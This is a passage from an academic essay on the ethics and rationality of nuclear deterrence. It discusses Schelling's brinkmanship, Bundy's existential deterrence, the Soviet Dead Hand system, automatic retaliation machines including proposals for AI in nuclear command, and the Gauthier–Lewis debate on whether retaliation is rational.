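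The crisis doesn't prove that the shared risk moved Khrushchev. The Americans were far stronger around Cuba, and the submarine commanders reported that the forces hunting them were "a hundred times stronger than ours". Khrushchev may have withdrawn partly to avoid losing a conventional battle. The tactic also has a weakness, because a risk can deter only people who know about it. The Americans did not know about the torpedo aboard B-59, so it made the crisis more dangerous without making their navy more careful.

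### How much risk is enough?

Suppose an opponent gains *W* by going ahead with some aggressive act, gets *S* by holding back, and loses *D* in a disaster. If he goes ahead, the disaster happens with probability *r*. His expected result is then

(1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*.

The threat deters him if holding back is better than this:

*S* > (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*.

Moving the terms that contain *r* to one side gives *r*(*W* + *D*) > *W* − *S*, so the condition for success is

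*r* > (*W* − *S*)/(*W* + *D*).

If *W* is 10, *S* is 0 and *D* is 990, the right-hand side is 10/1,000, so any risk above 1% is enough. Schelling derives the same result on a simpler scale, where going ahead is worth 1, holding back is worth 0 and the disaster is worth −*X*. The minimum risk is then 1/(1 + *X*).

| Opponent | *W* | *S* | *D* | Risk must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 10 | 0 | 990 | 1% |
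| One who gets something for holding back | 10 | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |
| One who fears the disaster less | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% |

A concession can therefore replace some of the risk. If the withdrawal of the missiles from Turkey made retreat less damaging for Khrushchev, Kennedy needed less risk to bring it about. The last row is more worrying, because a government that mistakes this kind of opponent for the one in the basic case might run a 2% risk without deterring anyone.

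The opponent must also believe that the state will run the risk. Say the defending state loses 20 if it gives way and 1,000 in a disaster. Choosing the disaster to avoid losing 20 would be absurd, so an opponent can ignore a threat to do that. But a 1.5% risk of disaster has an expected loss of only 15. If the state thinks that running this risk will make the opponent back down, it does better to run it than to give way, and the opponent can see this. With these figures, a risk between 1% and 2% is both large enough to deter and small enough to be credible.

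Schelling adds a reason for keeping the risk low even when a state could commit itself to certain retaliation. Threats sometimes fail because the opponent never hears them, misunderstands them or has lost control of his forces. Suppose this happens one time in ten. A threat of certain disaster then has an expected loss of 100, five times the loss from giving way. A threat of a 1.5% risk has an expected loss of about 3.5, even counting the 20 that the state loses when the opponent goes ahead and no disaster follows. The smaller threat is therefore better for the state that makes it, as well as for everyone else.

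In practice no leader can set *r* at 1.5%. Schelling remarks that a government can't just announce that yesterday it was 2% ready for all-out war and today it is 7%. It has to do things that make the situation harder to control, and nobody knows how much harder. Surviving one crisis also doesn't show that the next will be safe. Schelling points out that someone who pulls the trigger once in Russian roulette and lives has no reason to think the game harmless. Ten crises with a 1% risk each add up to a risk of nearly 10%.

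### Bundy's existential deterrence

Two decades after the missile crisis, Bundy argued that nuclear weapons deter without any such manoeuvres. He called this existential deterrence, because the mere existence of weapons that could survive an attack is enough to prevent one. As Barnett (2001) summarizes the reasoning in *What Deters?*, no attacker can be sure of destroying every enemy weapon in a first strike, because it doesn't know for certain how reliable and accurate its own missiles are or whether the other side will launch before they land. Some weapons will probably get through, and the prospect of even a few nuclear explosions on its own territory should stop any government. Bundy also stressed how little anyone knows about what would happen during or after a nuclear war, an argument Lewis takes up in *Devil's bargains and the real world*.

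Like Schelling, Bundy relies on uncertainty. Schelling thinks a leader has to create it by doing something dangerous, but Bundy thinks it is always present, so a government doesn't need to take that risk. If Bundy is right, a government can deter an attack without announcing a plan to destroy cities, or even having one.

The strategist Lawrence Freedman reviewed the argument under the title "I Exist, Therefore I Deter" and called it "immensely seductive". The argument requires only that nuclear forces not be vulnerable, provocative, harmful to arms control or liable to go off by accident. If they meet these conditions, it does not matter which weapons a government buys, how many it has, where it puts them or what it aims them at. This appeals to anyone tired of arguing about missile numbers, but governments still have to make those choices, and the theory gives them very little help.

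Barnett's more basic objection is that Bundy's reasoning assumes every adversary fears what Americans fear. Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War. In 1918 the new Soviet government signed away a third of its population and more than half of its industry to get out of a war. These examples show that *D* varies, and that a danger that deters one opponent may not deter another. They don't show that any government would accept nuclear explosions on its cities in exchange for a conquest, since Germany and Japan were already at war and the Soviet government was trying to leave one.

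Barnett also doubts that weapons deter just by existing. He asks whether a robber would be more afraid of a gun pointed at him or of one upstairs in a dresser drawer, and quotes Michael Quinlan: "Weapons deter by the possibility of their use, and by no other route." Barnett was attacking Admiral Stansfield Turner's proposal to store warheads at least 300 miles from their missiles, so the drawer comparison is less damaging to Bundy, who assumed that the weapons would be ready enough to survive an attack and be used in reply. Still, a missile can't be used unless people have maintained it, chosen possible targets and trained a crew, so even deterrence by existence depends on these people and their readiness to act.

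That readiness need not be a settled intention to retaliate. A hospital may train its staff for emergency amputations without having decided to amputate anyone's leg. But if the crews have resolved to fire on command, McMahan's point about the chain of command applies here as it did to bluffing.

The missile crisis only partly supports Bundy. Fear of nuclear war seems to have made Kennedy and Khrushchev more cautious once they were in danger. But it did not stop Khrushchev from sending the missiles or Kennedy from challenging him over them. On B-59, Savitsky may have called for the torpedo because he believed war had already started.

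### Does risk escape the principle?

A leader of Kavka's nation N who accepts WIP could give up the intention to retaliate and instead put her forces on alert in a crisis, knowing that this creates a small risk of all-out war. She would not intend a massacre, even conditionally, and would do everything she could to avoid one once her rival backed down. She would therefore lack the intention that the natural lawyers condemned.

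She does intend to create the risk, though. If it is wrong to expose millions of people to that danger, WIP implies that it is also wrong to intend to do so. She therefore avoids violating WIP only if creating the risk is permissible, and WIP does not determine whether it is.

Criminal law deals with similar cases. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty of reckless endangerment if he recklessly puts someone else in danger of death or serious injury. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A man who fires a rifle across a busy road for fun is guilty even if he hits nobody and sincerely hopes not to. An ambulance driver who carefully goes through a red light also endangers people, but she has a good reason. So people who endanger others can be guilty even if they intend no harm, though a good enough reason can justify the risk.

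Schelling describes a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. Few people would blame him if the road were empty. If it were full of cyclists, he would need a much better justification, because they have threatened nobody and he is making them share the risk. In a nuclear crisis, almost everyone in danger is in the cyclists' position, including people in countries that have no part in the dispute.

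Even this comparison is too favorable to N's leader. The driver's threat works because the hitchhiker fears for himself, and it would work just as well without the cyclists. N's threat works partly because the rival government fears for its people. The leader's plan depends on endangering those people, though not on anyone's death, so Ramsey's complaint about the babies on the bumpers applies to her as much as to a leader who sincerely intends to retaliate.

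McMahan's principle about risk comes closer than WIP to capturing what seems wrong here, but it covers only deliberate use of the weapons. Schelling's threat may also work through pure accident. He imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. That war would kill people without anyone having decided at that moment to kill them. A principle that covers this case has to forbid imposing a grave danger on innocent people without sufficient justification, whether the danger comes from a later decision or from a machine.

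Kavka's distinction between risking killing and risking deliberate killing is hard to apply in a real crisis. If Savitsky had fired, he would have been aiming at warships he thought were attacking him, which would have been a terrible mistake but not an attempt to massacre civilians. The Americans might then have struck a military target, and the Soviet Union might have retaliated. The war could have reached cities in steps, without anyone having intended that at the start.

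### Paying for a clean intention

In the earlier invented figures for N, an attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people. A sincere intention to retaliate kept the chance of attack at 1%, so the expected death toll was 2 million. Suppose N's leader now gives up that intention and relies on uncertainty, and an attack would still have an even chance of leading to retaliation through panic, confusion or a decision made under pressure. If the chance of attack is *a*, the expected death toll is 150 million × *a*.

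If Bundy is right that uncertainty deters as well as a firm intention, *a* stays at 1% and the expected toll falls to 1.5 million. N then has no reason to keep the intention, and was never in a special deterrent situation. If the rival is harder to frighten and *a* rises to 3%, the expected toll is 4.5 million. The break-even chance of attack is about 1.3%, and nobody could measure the difference between that and 1%.

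Deliberate brinkmanship with a 1.5% risk of a war that would kill 200 million people adds 3 million expected deaths in a single crisis. That is already more than the toll from the sincere intention, and the leader may face another crisis next year.

A natural lawyer can reply that these totals are irrelevant, because someone who intends to retaliate has chosen people's deaths, while someone who only runs a risk has not. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why the people in danger should accept a higher chance of being killed so that a foreign leader can avoid a wrongful intention. They could complain that both leaders endanger them to control their government, and that the leader without the wrongful intention might be endangering them more.

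The objection is much weaker against a state that keeps its weapons quietly and stays out of crises. It can delay launching on a warning, keep nuclear weapons away from ships that might meet an enemy, and make sure its captains recognize a signal to surface. These measures reduce the chance of an accident without removing the uncertainty Bundy relied on. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent by raising the risk of war, however, has a reason not to reduce that risk too much.

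## The Soviet Perimeter system: handing retaliation to a machine

The danger in the missile crisis came from events that neither leader fully controlled. A leader can also give up control deliberately, by building a device that will retaliate against an attack regardless of what anyone wants at the time. The closest known approach to such a device is Perimeter, a Soviet command system often called the Dead Hand. It was designed to send launch orders after an attack had killed the people entitled to give them. If a machine retaliates, nobody has to decide on a massacre after the attack. It is less clear whether the leader who installed the machine has avoided a wrongful intention or acted on one early.

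### How Perimeter works

The Soviet high command feared an attack that would kill it before it could respond. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records interviews with former Soviet officials, including Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the missile forces. Korobushin said that satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order then needed only 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. The leaders, if still alive, therefore had roughly ten minutes to decide. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who joined the conversation, thought the only possible target of the new American Pershing II missiles in Europe was the leadership in Moscow.

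Perimeter relies on command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and, in flight, broadcast launch orders to other missiles. Missilery.info dates the first test launch to 26 December 1979. *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a fuller test on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at a test site, and the rocket relayed it to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. Blair wrote that in a war, missiles would launch this way without any help from their crews. The system went on combat duty in January 1985, according to Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*.

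Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson's description of how Perimeter works. A high official must first switch it on in a crisis. It then uses seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detects any, it tests whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it treats this as a sign that somebody is alive to give orders. If the links are down, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes this as putting retaliation in the hands of a single man.

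The witnesses disagree about whether the system needed a human operator. Korobushin told his interviewer that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, he said that it was not on and that commanders would activate it only in a crisis. But Hines and colleagues also interviewed Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger but that it was never built. According to Surikov, the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeev, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself. Blair reported that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet planners had considered full automation but dropped it, leaving the men in the bunker as a safeguard.

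All these accounts are compatible with automatic command rockets, but they disagree about what triggers the launch. Most likely a few officers launch the rockets, once sensor readings and silence from Moscow meet the conditions that permit it. Nobody outside Russia seems to know whether those officers are free to refuse. They sound like technicians completing a task in Blair's account, whereas Hoffman's makes them sound like people making a decision.

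Perimeter, or something very like it, still exists. In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show that the Russian military had rebuilt a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, replied that Russia could not have reactivated a system it had never switched off for good. Podvig accepts that the bunker was significantly upgraded but sees no sign that Russian command principles have changed. On this account, the leaders can issue a preliminary command once the early-warning system has detected an attack. That is later than the crisis activation Korobushin described, and it would leave the system dormant for longer.

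### Kahn's machine and the film's

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a much simpler device. A computer deep underground would be connected to sensors across the United States and to a weapon capable of killing everyone on Earth. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set off the weapon. Kahn called this a doomsday machine. He observed that it had most of the qualities strategists wanted in a deterrent, since it was frightening, persuasive, fairly cheap and certain to respond. But he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people.

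The figures for nation N support him. Without a deterrent, N faced 10 million expected deaths. A machine that would kill eight billion people causes more expected deaths than that if the chance of its going off, for any reason, is more than one in 800.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine. After a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack, the Soviet ambassador reveals that a single bomb will trigger the machine, which will destroy all life and cannot be switched off. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that such a machine is useless if its owners keep it secret, and the ambassador explains that the premier had planned to announce it the following Monday.

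In *The Dead Hand*, Smith (2009) finds the sensors in the film strikingly similar to Perimeter's. The machines differ in most other ways. Perimeter is normally off, has human operators, and launches ordinary nuclear missiles at an enemy instead of killing everyone. But the Soviet government made the same mistake as in the film by telling nobody about its machine. A device the Americans had never heard of could not make them more cautious. They may have expected the Soviet Union to retaliate anyway, but that expectation would have deterred them just as much without the machine.

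Announcing the machine might not have been enough either. Any government can claim to have one, and an enemy who suspects a bluff will want evidence. Convincing evidence, such as the location of the bunker and the frequency of the radio signals, might also help him disable the machine. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson as saying that the Soviets worried about this. Russian officials have since hinted at the system. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, advised Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, adding that it "doesn't even exist". According to NDTV's *After 'Dead Hand' Threat, Trump Moves Two Nuclear Submarines Near Russia*, Trump responded by repositioning two submarines.

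According to Thompson's sources, the secret device was also meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who sees missiles on radar and believes he must fire within ten minutes or never may fire in response to a false alarm. If he knows that his country can strike back even after he is dead, he can wait. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Soviet designer, Zheleznyakov, who said that the point was to "cool down all these hotheads". The device could serve this purpose while remaining secret, because the leaders it was meant to restrain knew about it.

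The argument that the doomsday machine is a safety measure is sound as far as it goes, although its designers have an obvious motive to make it. In Kavka's terms, the machine has an autonomous effect, but on its owner's behaviour instead of the enemy's. It saves lives if it lowers the risk of a hasty launch by more than its own errors raise the risk of a mistaken one. That added risk is not negligible, and RAND lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

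### Three agents of retaliation

A leader whose threat nobody believes can make it more credible by passing control of the retaliation to someone or something else. The three agents Kavka lists are a person whom everyone knows to be eager to punish the offence, a machine programmed to retaliate automatically, and the leader's own future self, after she has changed her values enough to be willing to retaliate.

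Each way of ensuring retaliation has a drawback. Someone vengeful enough to be relied on after an attack may be dangerous before one. A machine does not act out of revenge, but it cannot tell when the explosions its sensors detect come from an accident at a depot. A leader who corrupts herself keeps sole control of the weapons but should no longer be trusted with them.

Blair argued that the United States had its own version of a doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people than the Soviet system. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter checks for nearly the same conditions. The American arrangement relied on the commanders' willingness to retaliate if the president was dead, though they were not zealots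 of the sort Kavka had in mind.

For Kavka, a leader needs to corrupt herself only if no other agent can retaliate for her. A retaliation machine therefore removes two of his three paradoxes whenever she can build one. A rational and good leader cannot intend to retaliate, but she can build the machine because she has excellent reasons to do so now. She can do this without becoming vengeful or irrational, as long as she makes sure that nobody, including her, can switch it off. Otherwise she would switch it off after an attack, and her rival could predict that.

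### Has the leader already done it?

Suppose N's leader installs such a machine, aimed at the rival's cities. Until it is finished, she intends to finish it. Under the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP), that intention is wrong if installing the machine is wrong. Once it is finished, she cannot intend to retaliate, even conditionally, because she will have no part in the retaliation. She may even hope that the machine is faulty. WIP does not by itself determine whether installing it was wrong, just as it does not determine whether a leader acts wrongly by deliberately creating a risk of war.

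One could answer that installing the machine is itself the act of killing. Finkelstein and Katz's *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* gives the example of a man who poisons his wife's tea. She dies only when she drinks it, but poisoning the tea was an act of killing. By the same reasoning, if the rival attacks, N's leader killed millions of people on the day she armed the machine, and if it never attacks, she has killed nobody. Yet she did the same thing with the same knowledge in both cases, so the moral judgment of her choice can't depend on whether the rival attacks.

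Perhaps, then, she has only created a risk, though not quite the kind that Kavka's speeding driver creates, or his youth who joins a street gang. Unlike the driver, she would not regard the deaths as an accident, because the machine would be doing what she built it to do. And while the youth expects to make a later choice, she has already made hers, and only whether its condition will be met remains open.

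This description seems the most accurate, and it reflects badly on N's leader. The natural lawyers objected that a deterrent intention already commits a person to murder. But a person with an ordinary intention can still repent, as Grisez allowed of his terrorist, whereas N's leader has arranged things so that repenting would make no difference. Anyone who objects to the intention because it is a commitment should therefore object more strongly to the machine.

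Someone who objects only to the risk will compare probabilities. With a 1% chance of attack and certain retaliation, the machine produces 2 million expected deaths, the same as a leader who firmly intends to retaliate. But machines also make mistakes. If there is a probability *f* that the machine fires when nobody has attacked, and the rival then retaliates in turn, 200 million people die. The expected toll, in millions, is roughly

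2 + 200*f*.

A 1% chance of a mistake by the machine doubles the expected toll to 4 million, and at 4% the machine is no better than having no deterrent. Humans also misread radar screens, so the machine's error rate should be compared with theirs, not with perfection.

Perimeter does much less than N's imaginary machine to free a Soviet or Russian leader from intending to retaliate. Because the system is normally off, a leader who plans to switch it on in a crisis has an ordinary conditional intention. If the officers in the bunker must then act, they too need the kind of intention that the machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

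### Mechanical punishment and the right to threaten

Some philosophers have used retaliation machines to explain why punishment can be justified. In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn imagined devices that would detect a crime and punish the criminal without any further human decision. If people may protect themselves by setting up such devices, they have a right to create a real threat of punishment, and Quinn thought that the right to punish derives from this right to threaten. This reverses the usual view that a state may threaten a thief with prison because it would be entitled to imprison him.

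Daniel Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, accepts that the devices can be justified. He starts from the principle that if someone's wrongdoing forces a choice between harming him and suffering harm oneself, justice permits harming him, provided the harm is roughly proportionate. A publicly announced device distributes danger similarly, making innocent people safer and putting only those who attack them anyway at greater risk. The attackers have no right to attack anyone, and they can avoid the danger by not attacking.

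Farrell denies that an ordinary threat works the same way. Installing a device is one act and needs one justification, but someone who makes a threat and then carries it out acts twice and must justify each act. Farrell imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom threatens to kill the other if he attempts murder. The other attempts it anyway, fails, and then has such a complete change of heart that he will certainly never attack anyone again. Killing him now would protect nobody, so although the threat was justified, carrying it out would not be, unless one believes in retribution for its own sake.

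On Farrell's view, a threat can still affect how much punishment is permissible. Suppose an attacker has made his victim less safe, and six months' imprisonment would restore the victim's earlier level of safety. The victim had threatened two years, the term needed to prevent a second attack. The extra eighteen months would be hard to justify without that warning, but Farrell thinks the warning makes them permissible, because people would soon stop believing a decent person who could never enforce her threats. To be permissible, the two-year punishment must have been threatened in advance and must provide some future protection.

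N's retaliation after an all-out attack fails the second half of this test, since N has no future left to protect. So even if everyone in the rival country were guilty, Farrell's argument would allow N to install a machine but not to fire the missiles by hand. This is surprising, because the same people would die for the same offence in both cases.

Finkelstein and Katz find it too surprising to accept. They begin with a householder whom the law does not let kill a thief merely to save a television set. It seems permissible for him to threaten to shoot, since a threat hurts nobody and may stop the theft. If so, it seems permissible to make the threat credible with a spring gun, a firearm rigged to shoot an intruder, as long as a notice warns people about it. And if a gun may shoot the thief automatically, it is hard to see why the householder may not shoot him himself. Finkelstein and Katz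 use the term "bootstrapping" for this series of small steps to the conclusion that he may do what everyone agreed at the start he may not.

Farrell would not take the last step, because pulling the trigger is a separate act. Finkelstein and Katz reply that the line between a machine and a resolute person is artificial, since a man can make himself almost as automatic as a spring gun by deciding to shoot and refusing to reconsider. They suggest judging the threat and its execution as parts of one plan. If the whole plan is justified, carrying out the threat may be permissible even though the same act would be wrong on its own. The plan must be proportionate, so nobody may threaten a nuclear strike to keep people off a lawn. But they think a massive strike that would be wrong as a first strike might be permissible as retaliation after a justified threat has failed.

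If they are right, N is not in a special deterrent situation, because retaliating would no longer be wrong. But their reply to Farrell is not convincing. Unlike a spring gun, a man who refuses to reconsider can still lower his gun, and he is responsible for not lowering it. A person may have good reasons to stick to a plan, but resembling a machine doesn't give him one.

The first step in the argument for the machine, the defence of spring guns, is also open to doubt. Finkelstein and Katz borrow it from Lawrence Alexander, who compared spring guns to natural dangers. An owner may keep his jewels on a mountain top, and he need not bring them down when a thief announces that he will climb up or die trying. But a spring gun, unlike a mountain, is put there to kill thieves, and it would shoot a firefighter too. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser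 whom a shotgun trap had wounded in an empty farmhouse, although the owners had suffered a series of break-ins.

### When the device kills somebody else

All of these devices injure the wrongdoer, and they are defensible mostly because he has been warned and can walk away. Farrell explicitly limits his argument to threats against wrongdoers, which excludes threats against innocent people the wrongdoers care about.

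A nuclear retaliation machine is more like a spring gun that leaves the burglar alone and shoots his daughter in her bed across town. A warning on the door would not help, because the daughter can't make her father obey it. Suppose the gun would deter so many murderous burglars that it was expected to save five lives for every child it killed. The plan would then be proportionate in the sense that Finkelstein and Katz require, but the daughter could still object, as Ramsey does, that the owner was using her life to control her father.

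Dworkin's distinction between his two missile-redirecting devices also applies to Alexander's mountain. Suppose the thief's climb might start an avalanche that would bury a village below. If the owner chose the mountain for its height, the danger to the village is a side effect, and he should ask whether his jewels are worth that risk. If he chose it because the thief's family lives in the village, he is using the danger to the villagers as part of his defence.

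A machine that could find and kill only the leaders who had ordered an attack would avoid this objection, and Quinn's and Farrell's arguments might well justify it. No such machine exists, however, and by Korobushin's account the Dead Hand would launch every missile the Soviet Union had left. The philosophical defence of automatic retaliation therefore gives the Dead Hand very little support.

### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

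In August 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that the United States build its own Dead Hand. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles might soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses the president had chosen in advance.

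A system meant to save time would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect, because it would have to act on warnings, before anything had exploded. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and silence from the General Staff, both of which are hard to mistake for something else. The faster system would also lose the benefit that the Soviet designers claimed for Perimeter, which was that it let leaders wait. Because it would have to interpret ambiguous evidence, the president who installed it would not know exactly what she had ordered it to do, whereas N's leader knew the condition on which her machine would fire.

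Governments have mostly rejected the idea of handing retaliation to a machine in public, but they have not agreed on rules. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the annual American defence act made it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use them. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

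The principle is also vaguer than it sounds. If an officer in the bunker has to send the final order, Perimeter arguably satisfies it. A president who chose every response in advance could claim to have made the decision herself, as a prime minister does in a letter of last resort. To exclude such systems, a rule would have to require somebody to decide after the attack, with the power to say no.

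Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and paragraphs 198 to 200 of Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* discuss the delegation of lethal decisions. This concern applies to an AI system that judges whether an attack is under way. It applies less well to a simple trigger such as a pressure sensor, because the choice belongs entirely to whoever connected the sensor to the missiles. If killing the innocent is absolutely prohibited, retaliation against cities is just as wrong when a person orders it, so delegation is not the main thing wrong with automating it.

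Delegating retaliation to a machine, however, removes the chance that a person will refuse. Someone who receives the order to retaliate, or finds that the decision has fallen to him, may look at what has already happened and refuse to add to it. That possibility weakens deterrence, which is the reason for wanting a machine. But if retaliation would be wrong, the officer's ability to refuse is the last protection for the people in the enemy's cities.

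## After an attack: Gauthier and Lewis on whether to retaliate

Suppose N has no retaliation machine, the attack has come, and N's commander-in-chief can still give orders. She adopted a policy of retaliation because it was the best way to prevent this attack, and it has failed. Kavka assumes that she should now not retaliate. David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher who tried to derive much of morality from rational self-interest, disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), arguing that if it was rational to adopt the policy, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis replied that year, and Gauthier withdrew the argument ten years later.

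Gauthier was writing about rationality rather than morality, but the puzzle has the same structure. On the usual view, an act is rational if it serves the agent's aims, whatever they are, at least as well as anything else she could do. The counterpart of the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP) is that it is irrational to intend what it would be irrational to do. Gauthier accepted this counterpart and agreed with Kavka that a deterrent intention can be rational, so he had to conclude that retaliating can be rational too. Lewis points out that the moral question and the question about rationality have the same answer for someone whose aims are morally good and urgent enough.

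### When the policy is worth adopting

Give the value 1 to the best outcome for N, in which nobody attacks, and 0 to the worst, in which the rival attacks and N retaliates. An attack without retaliation is worth *u*, which is somewhere in between. Without a policy of retaliation the chance of an attack is *p*, and with the policy it falls to *q*. N's expected value without the policy is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *u* = 1 − *p* + *pu*.

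With the policy, N retaliates if the rival attacks, so its expected value is

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0 = 1 − *q*.

The policy is better if 1 − *q* > 1 − *p* + *pu*. This simplifies to *p* − *q* > *pu*, and dividing by *p* gives the condition

*u* < (*p* − *q*)/*p*.

The right-hand side is the proportion by which the policy reduces the chance of an attack. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.02, that proportion is 0.9, so N should adopt the policy whenever *u* is below 0.9. With *u* at 0.3, the policy is worth 0.98 and doing without it is worth 0.86. If *u* were 0.95, doing without it would be worth 0.99. N would then do better without the policy, because it could live almost as well after an unanswered attack and would have little reason to risk something far worse.

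In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) describes the same comparison in words, using a story about two farmers who share the work of maintaining a lane. The first proposes to stop, knowing that the second needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. The second considers threatening to let it fall into ruin. He adds the gain from a successful threat and the loss from a failed one, each weighted by its probability, and compares the total with maintaining the lane alone. Without a threat, his neighbour is certain to stop, so *p* is 1 and the condition becomes *u* < 1 − *q*.

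The calculation assumes that N will certainly retaliate if its rival attacks. Brams and Kilgour, who use game theory to study the superpowers, think Gauthier's reasoning is sensible only if some earlier commitment guarantees retaliation. After an attack, N gets 0.3 if it holds its fire and 0 if it retaliates. A rival who expects N to prefer 0.3 has nothing to fear from the policy, so *q* will be no lower than *p*.

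Whether retaliating would make things worse for N depends on the scale of the attack and on what N's government cares about. Kavka observes that strategists usually have a limited attack in mind, after which retaliation would provoke another strike on whatever is left. After an all-out attack, a government that cared only about its own people might have nothing more to lose, and one that wanted revenge would prefer to retaliate. For these governments *u* would be zero or less, and retaliating would be immoral but not irrational. N's leader has Gauthier's problem after an all-out attack only if she cares about the people she would kill.

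### Why Gauthier would have retaliated

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs Gauthier's argument. A rational person cannot intend to do what she believes it would be irrational to do. But it is rational for N's leader to intend to retaliate, because 0.98 is better than 0.86. Gauthier infers that retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh remarks that this sounds like arguing that something must be true because it would be convenient. He then suggests Gauthier could reply that serving one's aims may be what makes an act rational, even though convenience doesn't make a belief true.

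Gauthier's argument depends on evaluating dispositions before acts. Someone who picks the best act on every occasion will never carry out a threat when doing so would leave her worse off. Other people know this, so she can get only 0.86. Someone who picks the best disposition, and then acts on it without recalculating, can get 0.98. Gauthier thought the second person was more rational, and that her acts were rational because they came from the best disposition.

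Kavka replies by imagining an eccentric billionaire who gives a fortune to everyone who has some plainly irrational trait. People with the trait do better than people without it, and it might be rational to try to acquire it. The trait would still be irrational, and so would any actions it caused. This seems right, and N's leader is worse off than the people the billionaire rewards, because her trait was supposed to keep the peace and has not.

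Gauthier also objected that if adopting the policy is rational and carrying it out is not, as Kavka holds, then the same person is both rational and irrational, although nothing in her has changed. Kavka answers that something has changed, because she could form the intention only by making herself partly irrational. He grants that people often do well to follow plans instead of calculating afresh each time, since plans save effort and help people cooperate. But they normally think it rational to reconsider a plan when a great deal is at stake and they have learned something important, and both are true after a nuclear attack.

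MacIntosh reports an objection by the philosopher Mark Vorobej, who argued that retaliation is irrational even by Gauthier's own standard. A readiness to retaliate is the best disposition for N's leader before the attack, but a readiness to hold back is best afterward, so a person who acts on the best disposition will not fire. Gauthier had already argued that the leader took the possibility of failure into account when she adopted the policy, and that she would be counting it twice if she reconsidered now. MacIntosh thinks this is a mistake, because the leader's original calculation also covered a possible future in which the threat worked. Only the future in which it failed remains, and there the disposition does nothing but harm.

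MacIntosh nevertheless agrees with Gauthier that retaliating can be rational, but thinks Gauthier defended this claim in the wrong way. In MacIntosh's view, people sometimes have reason to change what they want. If N's leader can best serve her present aims by coming to prefer retaliation, she should come to prefer it, and retaliating will then serve the aims she has. Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote to *Devil's bargains and the real world*. He conceded that a person who implants in herself a desire to retaliate will satisfy that desire by retaliating. But he thought that if the desire conflicts with nearly everything else she cares about, satisfying it is rational only "in a minimal sense".

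### Lewis's two acts

Lewis admired most of Gauthier's paper but rejected its inference that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. Gauthier had written that nobody who accepts a deterrent policy can consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis replied that forming the intention and later retaliating are different acts with different consequences, so one can be right and the other wrong. He applied this argument to morality as well as to rationality.

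In everyday life, a right act can lead to a wrong one. A sailor who breaks his leg at sea may be right to drink half a bottle of rum before a surgeon sets it, even though he knows that rum makes him violent. He would still be wrong to punch the surgeon. Nobody thinks that his reasons for drinking are also reasons to punch the surgeon, or that he should have refused the rum because punching people is wrong.

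Unlike the sailor, who doesn't plan the punch, N's leader has to plan the retaliation. Finkelstein and Katz, who judge a threat and its execution as parts of one plan, could object that Lewis splits up something she chose as a whole. But when she has to decide whether to give the order, she can no longer choose the whole plan. It was justified by the prevention of the attack, which has already happened, and the only part she can still carry out is the killing.

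Lewis therefore seems to have answered the charge of inconsistency, but his reply doesn't show how a rational and good leader could form the intention, which Kavka thought impossible.

### How Gauthier changed his mind

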